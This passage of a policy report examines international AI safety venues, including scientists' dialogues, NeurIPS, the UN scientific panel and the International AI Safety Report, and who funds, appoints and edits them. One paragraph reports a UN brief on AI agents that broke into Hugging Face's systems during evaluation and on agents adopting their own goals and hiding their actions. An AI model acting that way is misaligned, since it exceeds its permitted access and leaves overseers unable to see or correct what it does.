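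The scientists in Venice also urged states to encourage AI safety institutes in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024). China has since set up a government-backed network for AI safety. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who signed the Venice statement, told China-US Focus that the network is equivalent to other countries' institutes. The statement may not have prompted the network, because Sheehan had reported rumours before the Venice meeting that prominent people in China were already lobbying for an institute.

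Concern about losing control of AI has also entered more technical documents. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found it in a new Chinese roadmap for AI standards less than three months after the Shanghai dialogue. An official at a Chinese government research institute that works on AI standards had signed the Shanghai statement. Researchers could learn more by comparing drafts of such standards from before and after a dialogue, as they can with drafts of California's AI bill.

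### Singapore's research agenda

The consensus from the Singapore Conference on AI in April 2025 is narrower and covers only technical research. More than 100 people from 11 countries contributed, including some from American and Chinese institutions. The consensus divides the research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling those systems once they are in use.

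A small state like Singapore can host such a meeting more easily than the United States or China, since neither needs to worry that Singapore will use it to take the lead in AI. Singapore also had contacts to draw on. Kwok-Yan Lam, the executive director of its AI Safety Institute, had signed the Beijing and Venice statements, and an official from its media and communications regulator had signed the Venice one. The conference took place while many AI researchers were already in the city for a large academic meeting.

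Limiting the subject to research avoids the arguments over regulation that divide governments. It may also help rivals cooperate, because some safety technologies are useful to a country even when its adversary has them. Sheehan cites the United States sharing technology with the Soviet Union to prevent accidental nuclear explosions. But he wrote in 2024 that no comparable technology existed for AI, and that even if one did, sharing it would face enormous political and technical obstacles.

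The narrow subject also makes it easy for governments to welcome the consensus without changing anything. It includes no proposals for laws, and a ministry can support research it already planned to fund. The best sign of influence would be new grants for problems on the list, especially ones funders had neglected. Now that a second edition is out, researchers can begin to compare what scientists requested with what governments and companies later funded.

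### Why Bommasani wants NeurIPS to advise governments

Most AI research conferences have no formal role in policy. Bommasani, who helped write the Californian experts' report, thinks the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) should have one. NeurIPS has met since 1987.

He distinguishes between producing evidence, summarizing it and forming a consensus about it. Researchers already produce evidence, and the International AI Safety Report summarizes it well, but he argues that nobody has a proper process for forming a consensus. Officials can learn from a summary that experts disagree about a question, but someone still has to bring those experts together and find out whether they can settle it.

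He sees two advantages in NeurIPS. It can bring scientists together, and more than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024. It also has a reputation few other meetings can match, since Google Scholar ranked it seventh among all scientific publication venues by a measure of recent citations. He considers the AI summits too political for this work and thinks the report's writers already have enough to do.

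He suggests inexpensive trials instead of a full imitation of the IPCC:

- A permanent working group could discuss policy questions throughout the year and present its conclusions at the conference.
- A special track could invite papers that survey scientists' views or examine why studies conflict.
- Debates could address open disagreements, with surveys before and after the conference to measure how far attendees agree.

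His examples are questions that depend on technical knowledge. The EU requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them with "state of the art" methods, but scientists have not agreed on which methods qualify. They also disagree about whether the amount of computing power used to train a model should determine if a law applies to it. That amount is easy to calculate but may be a poor guide to risk.

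Bommasani answers two objections. The first is that policy is outside the conference's scope. He replies that NeurIPS already accepts papers on AI policy, that peer review helps establish what a field believes, and that the conference has often expanded its subject. The second is that AI researchers disagree too much to reach consensus. He replies that climate scientists once did too, and that people with opposing views can still agree on better measurements or on how to resolve an uncertainty. He accepts that seeking consensus can lead a panel to play down extreme possibilities, which are what AI experts disagree about most.

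Bommasani's answer on industry influence is much less complete. NeurIPS depends heavily on funding from AI companies, and many of its leaders and attendees work for them. He writes that the conference can manage this much as it manages conflicts of interest when reviewing papers. But an editor can replace a reviewer who has a conflict, while a rule about computing power could affect the employers of thousands of attendees. Excluding these attendees would remove much of the expertise, and including them would give critics an obvious reason to doubt the result.

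The large attendance also helps less than it seems to, because sixteen thousand people cannot negotiate a text. NeurIPS would still have to choose a small group, and others could dispute the choice. Bommasani assumes that a process that convinces AI scientists will probably convince policymakers too, but Cash and colleagues found that different audiences can judge the same process very differently. Bommasani also says the IPCC is influential partly because it involves governments, yet his trials give officials no role.

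NeurIPS does not appear to have adopted the plan. Its 2026 organizing committee includes chairs for position papers and ethics review but nobody responsible for forming a consensus on policy.

### The NeurIPS sanctions dispute

In March 2026 the conference risked losing the confidence of Chinese scientists when its new handbook linked to a US government database of organizations under sanctions. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reports that the database included dozens of Chinese entities, among them the AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk, and that the handbook seemed to bar them and their collaborators from taking part.

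The China Association for Science and Technology, the country's largest association of scientific societies, responded within days. It stopped funding scholars to attend the 2026 conference and stopped accepting papers from that conference as leading achievements in applications for its own grants (*Statement*, 2026). The China Computer Federation, another professional body, joined the call for a boycott.

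NeurIPS (2026) apologized and corrected the link. It explained that the database covered far more restrictions than the conference had to follow, and blamed the error on a misunderstanding with its lawyers. The correction reopened the conference to many of the researchers concerned, but NeurIPS still has to obey American sanctions law. A body that wants to speak for the world's AI scientists would remain exposed to US government decisions, whatever its organizers intended.

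### A newer association

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI is a possible alternative with a clearer focus on safety. It held its first conference in Paris in February 2025, just before the summit there. Bommasani considers it promising but thinks it is too early to know what its role will be.

Stuart Russell leads the association, which gives it some access to policymakers. During the New Delhi summit he spoke for it at a meeting of AI Safety Connect, a group that holds events alongside AI summits and the UN General Assembly, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). But Russell also helped found the International Dialogues on AI Safety, so officials who listen to him may be responding to his own reputation or to the dialogues. Similar invitations for lesser-known members would make the association's standing easier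 to judge.

### How much of a trend the meetings can show

Only the summits and the scientists' dialogues have been held often enough for a rough comparison over time. The four summits took place within 27 months, each with a different host and theme, and the American government changed halfway through. The lists of signatories show that attendance widened, but nobody can tell whether the series would have kept its focus on safety under steadier conditions.

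The dialogues are easier to compare because they have kept the same organizers and many of the same participants. Bengio, Yao, Russell and the governance scholar Gillian Hadfield signed all of the first four statements. The number of signatories rose from 19 at Ditchley to 32 in Shanghai, including a few of the organizers' staff. The proposals also became more specific, moving from general cooperation to dangers such as deception and cyberattacks. These are signs of a stable and growing group, although its influence may take longer to appear. The first dialogue was only three years ago, and the ideas discussed by scientists at Pugwash took longer than that to be included in a treaty on missile defence.

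Officials will be able to check one of the group's predictions by the spring of 2027. The London statement warned that within a year, people with minimal technical skill and no state backing would gain some of the cyberattack capabilities of governments.

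## The record so far: who pays for AI venues, chooses their members and edits their texts

The organizers of AI assessments and dialogues generally call them independent. That claim is easier to judge by asking separately who pays, who chooses the members, who sets the questions and who edits the text. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for the first edition of the International AI Safety Report, and the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets out those for the UN panel. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) lists the panel's donors. In the table, "undisclosed" means that the venue's own report or statements omit the information.

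| Venue | Source of money | Who appoints | Who sets the questions | Who can change or block the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | UK government | The UK chose the chair, who chooses the writers; governments nominate advisers | The chair | The chair; advisers can have their disagreement noted |
| UN scientific panel | Existing UN resources, Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund (amounts undisclosed in July 2026) | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | The Assembly sets the subject; the panel chooses topics within it | The panel; its method for settling disagreements was undisclosed in July 2026 |
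| State summits | Host government | The host invites | The host chooses the theme | Governments, which can refuse to sign |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Undisclosed | The scientists who organize them | The organizers | Participants, who can refuse to sign |
| NeurIPS | AI companies, to a large extent | The conference's own leaders | The organizers, through their call for papers | Authors and reviewers; there is no joint text |

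Governments have much more say over the money and members of the two assessments than over their texts.

### Government sponsorship

The UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, the Montreal AI institute that Bengio founded, provide the secretariat for the International AI Safety Report. The UK also pays for the writing. *International Resource* (2025), a notice from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), explains that the department needed an outside organization to hire and pay technical specialists. The UK government gave Mila the contract without competition, for £720,000 over about ten months.

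In return, a government promotes the report. British and Indian ministers wrote forewords to the 2026 edition by Bengio and colleagues, and the British minister announced that the New Delhi summit would showcase it. The UK has no formal power over the wording, but under the rules the secretariat advises the chair on whom to recruit, coordinates edits after the governments' nominees comment, and helps make the report suitable for policymakers. These tasks give civil servants opportunities for informal influence that outsiders would find hard to detect.

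The arrangement also sends public money to organizations linked to the chair. Kahl (2026), in *One Expert, Many Seats*, points out that the first reason the government gave for choosing Mila was its "unique relationship" with Bengio. Officials assessed possible conflicts of interest, as the law requires, but when a member of the House of Lords asked to see the assessment or a summary, the minister did not agree to publish either. Bengio also sits on the advisory board of the Alignment Project, a British research fund that has awarded up to £697,756 to LawZero, another organization he founded. The government said the board has no role in choosing grants, but did not answer a question about what interests the board's members had declared.

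Kahl complains that each institution checks only its own decision, so nobody has to consider how one person's roles affect one another. He does not accuse Bengio of wrongdoing. The practical case for hiring Mila was also reasonable, since the writers answer to Bengio and Mila could employ them quickly.

Relying on one government is risky if its priorities change. The United States supported the first edition but, after a change of president, not the second. A similar change in Britain would matter more because Britain provides the funding. The Mila contract and Bengio's last documented term as chair both ended on 31 March 2026, and Kahl could not find evidence that the term had been renewed.

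In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment considered three possible permanent hosts. The government network of AI safety institutes was the logical successor but had an uncertain future. The OECD had done similar work but had a limited membership. The International Science Council had less political baggage than the others but weaker funding. None combined secure funding, wide membership and distance from governments.

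The UN panel does not depend on one government, but its funding and future are insecure. The General Assembly told the Secretary-General to support it "within existing resources". Members serve for three years, and the Assembly may decide in 2027 whether the panel continues under its current terms. Guterres, who proposed the first 40 members, will have left by then. In *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) consider the choice of his successor critical, partly for this reason.

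Governments also tried to protect the panel from the UN bureaucracy. Tony Oweke, the former negotiator for developing countries, writes for the Council on Foreign Relations that UN agencies compete for donors and lobby to expand their mandates. Member states were therefore unwilling to hand the secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and wanted several agencies to share the work. The UN says the office now coordinates the secretariat, with staff from two other agencies, and does not direct the panel's scientific work. Tucker and colleagues want a formal separation because the office has its own policy goals.

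### Company participation

AI companies know things about their unreleased systems that outside scientists cannot find out. The 2026 International AI Safety Report and the UN panel both try to use this knowledge, but they give companies different roles. Eighteen companies and about 30 civil society groups reviewed a draft of the report. Its writers, none of whom lists an AI developer as an affiliation, can ignore the companies' comments. Members of the UN panel help decide what its text says, and Oweke counts four among the 40 whose main job is at a large American technology company.

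Oweke reports that governments disagreed about how independent the panel should be from states but widely agreed on protecting it from large technology companies. The General Assembly required candidates to disclose any financial, professional or personal conflicts of interest, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. No more than two members may have the same affiliation. According to Kahl, officials assessed the declarations before nominating anyone and agreed on safeguards where necessary, such as having a member step aside from a decision.

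The public cannot see how well this works. Tucker and colleagues found no individual declarations in the panel's preliminary report. They compare three existing systems:

- The European Medicines Agency publishes each expert's declaration in a searchable database.
- The World Health Organization discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports.
- The IPCC keeps individual declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them.

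They recommend the first system for the UN panel, together with a standing committee and rules on when members must step aside. They also stress that missing information is not evidence that companies have captured the panel. The rules of the International AI Safety Report also call for openness about contributors' interests. The 2026 edition lists contributors' affiliations, which identify their employers but not their shareholdings or research grants.

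Even without any company employees, the assessments would still depend on companies for evidence. The UN's preliminary report warns that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems. Tucker and colleagues object that the report nonetheless relies heavily on figures from developers and people close to them, without explaining how it corrects for this. For example, flyingpenguin's hostile blog post *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI* traces the report's account of the hacking abilities of Mythos, a restricted-access Anthropic model, to two Anthropic web pages and a post by a participant in an Anthropic project. Those sources may be accurate, but they are not independent of one another.

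The panel has nevertheless published findings that companies would not welcome. In September it released a brief on AI agents that broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was evaluating them. The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarizes two of the brief's findings, that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity and that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they do. Employees of OpenAI's rivals would have had little reason to resist the first finding. The second applies more widely, so it is better evidence that the panel's company members did not prevent criticism of their industry.

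Asking a member to step aside works when only that member has a conflict of interest. It would do less for NeurIPS, because the conference itself depends on company money, as Bommasani acknowledges.

### Philanthropic funding

Foundations can support work that neither governments nor companies want to pay for. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a proposal for an international body to watch for signs that people are losing control of AI systems, recommends philanthropy as the body's main source of money, which would keep it from depending on the companies it monitors. The body would need about $50 million over its first two or three years. *Signals in the Noise* also acknowledges that the likely donors are mostly in the United States, with a smaller group in Britain, and share assumptions about AI risk that could affect what the body looks for.

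*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) is the best-known academic criticism of these donors' influence. It examines the web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions of people who worry about catastrophic risks from AI. Many of these people are drawn to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good possible, or to longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future. Ahmed and colleagues argue that these people form a single community whose institutions reinforce its beliefs, and that its members' jobs in companies, universities and policy organizations give them a lasting voice in public debate.

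Donations helped this community grow. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, financed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, supported many of its organizations and projects. The fund dissolved when his company, FTX, went bankrupt that same year. The community survived, but the episode illustrates two dangers of relying on a few donors: they may shape a field's ideas, and their money may suddenly disappear.

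Donors can also influence an assessment without funding it, because its writers can only summarize research that somebody has paid for. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), past AI safety grant programmes mainly supported technical work, although studies with human participants cost more and need more help. A panel that reviewed the resulting literature fairly would still find more about technical safeguards than about how people use AI.

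Critics have applied similar arguments to the UN panel. The journalist Nafeez Ahmed reported that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest after Byline Times revealed the panel's ties to funders of OpenAI and Anthropic. Tucker and colleagues think the preliminary report gives too much space to catastrophic risks and too little to the harms of existing systems, a balance that resembles the research interests of some prominent members. They do not doubt those members' integrity, but they want the panel to explain how it ranked its topics. The report also devotes a good deal of space to unequal access to AI, so it did not cover only one group's concerns. The academic critics have their own connections to the panel. Virginia Dignum, one of them, served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating it, and the website that published their article has received money from the Omidyar Network,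 one of the panel's donors.

Some replies accept part of the criticism. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a code requiring researchers to share their materials and document their attempts to find flaws, so that outsiders could challenge a close-knit group's claims. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that by building separate institutions, researchers escaped academia's problems but may have lost some of its strengths. Greater openness would help outsiders check the research, but it would not change who decides which questions get funding.

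The source of a grant does not make a finding wrong. Ahmed and colleagues describe how a community gained influence, but they do not test whether its warnings are correct.

### Concessions and access

If independence and access conflict, venues that accept more outside control should get closer to officials. Three AI venues fit this pattern:

- California's governor chose the leaders of the state's expert group and later signed a law that followed much of their advice.
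- Governments appoint the UN panel's members, and the resolution that created the panel lets its co-chairs brief the General Assembly up to twice a year.
- Britain chose the chair of the International AI Safety Report and pays for the writing, and governments have made room for the report at their summits.

In each case, the governments that received some control also granted access, and they usually arranged both at the start. These cases therefore cannot show that giving governments some control wins over officials who were not already interested.

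Other concessions achieved little. The United States could comment on the 2026 report and vote on the UN panel's members, but it supported neither the report nor the appointments. The Global Partnership on AI had governments as members from the start but never became the assessment body its founders planned.

No government appoints the participants in the scientists' dialogues or approves their statements, yet participants met senior Chinese officials in Beijing and Shanghai. Several already advised the Chinese government, so personal connections may have secured the access that other venues gained by giving governments formal control.

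The negotiations over the UN panel suggest that a scientific body can sometimes gain regular access to policymakers without letting governments control its text. Oweke writes that developing countries wanted governments to have a light role in guiding the panel's administration and a larger one in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. The General Assembly nonetheless adopted the resolution by consensus. It gives the panel regular access and does not require governments to approve its findings. It is too early to know whether governments will rely on a text they had no part in approving.

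Recording dissent is one measure that could improve both independence and access. Under the rules for the first International AI Safety Report, governments' nominees who still disagreed with a near-final draft could have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. This allowed a government to record its objection without being able to block the finding. The UN panel's preliminary report notes only that no member endorses every point, so readers cannot tell which findings the members disputed.

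A panel could also publish its drafts and the comments on them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggested that the UN panel's working groups publish preliminary drafts of their reports. Tucker and colleagues want the panel to publish its responses to experts' comments as well. Officials could then raise problems early, and everyone else could see which changes they had asked for. But this would take time, and the panel had only three months to write its first report.

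Mixed funding can also help, as when carmakers and a regulator paid equal shares of the Health Effects Institute's budget. The UN panel has four named donors, but it is hard to judge the panel's independence without knowing how much each gave. Each might provide a quarter of the donations, or one might provide 97%, which would leave the panel almost as dependent as if it had a single donor. Tucker and colleagues recommend pooling the contributions so that no donor's money pays for a particular piece of work. The General Assembly has already called for voluntary contributions to be public, so the UN could start by publishing the amounts.
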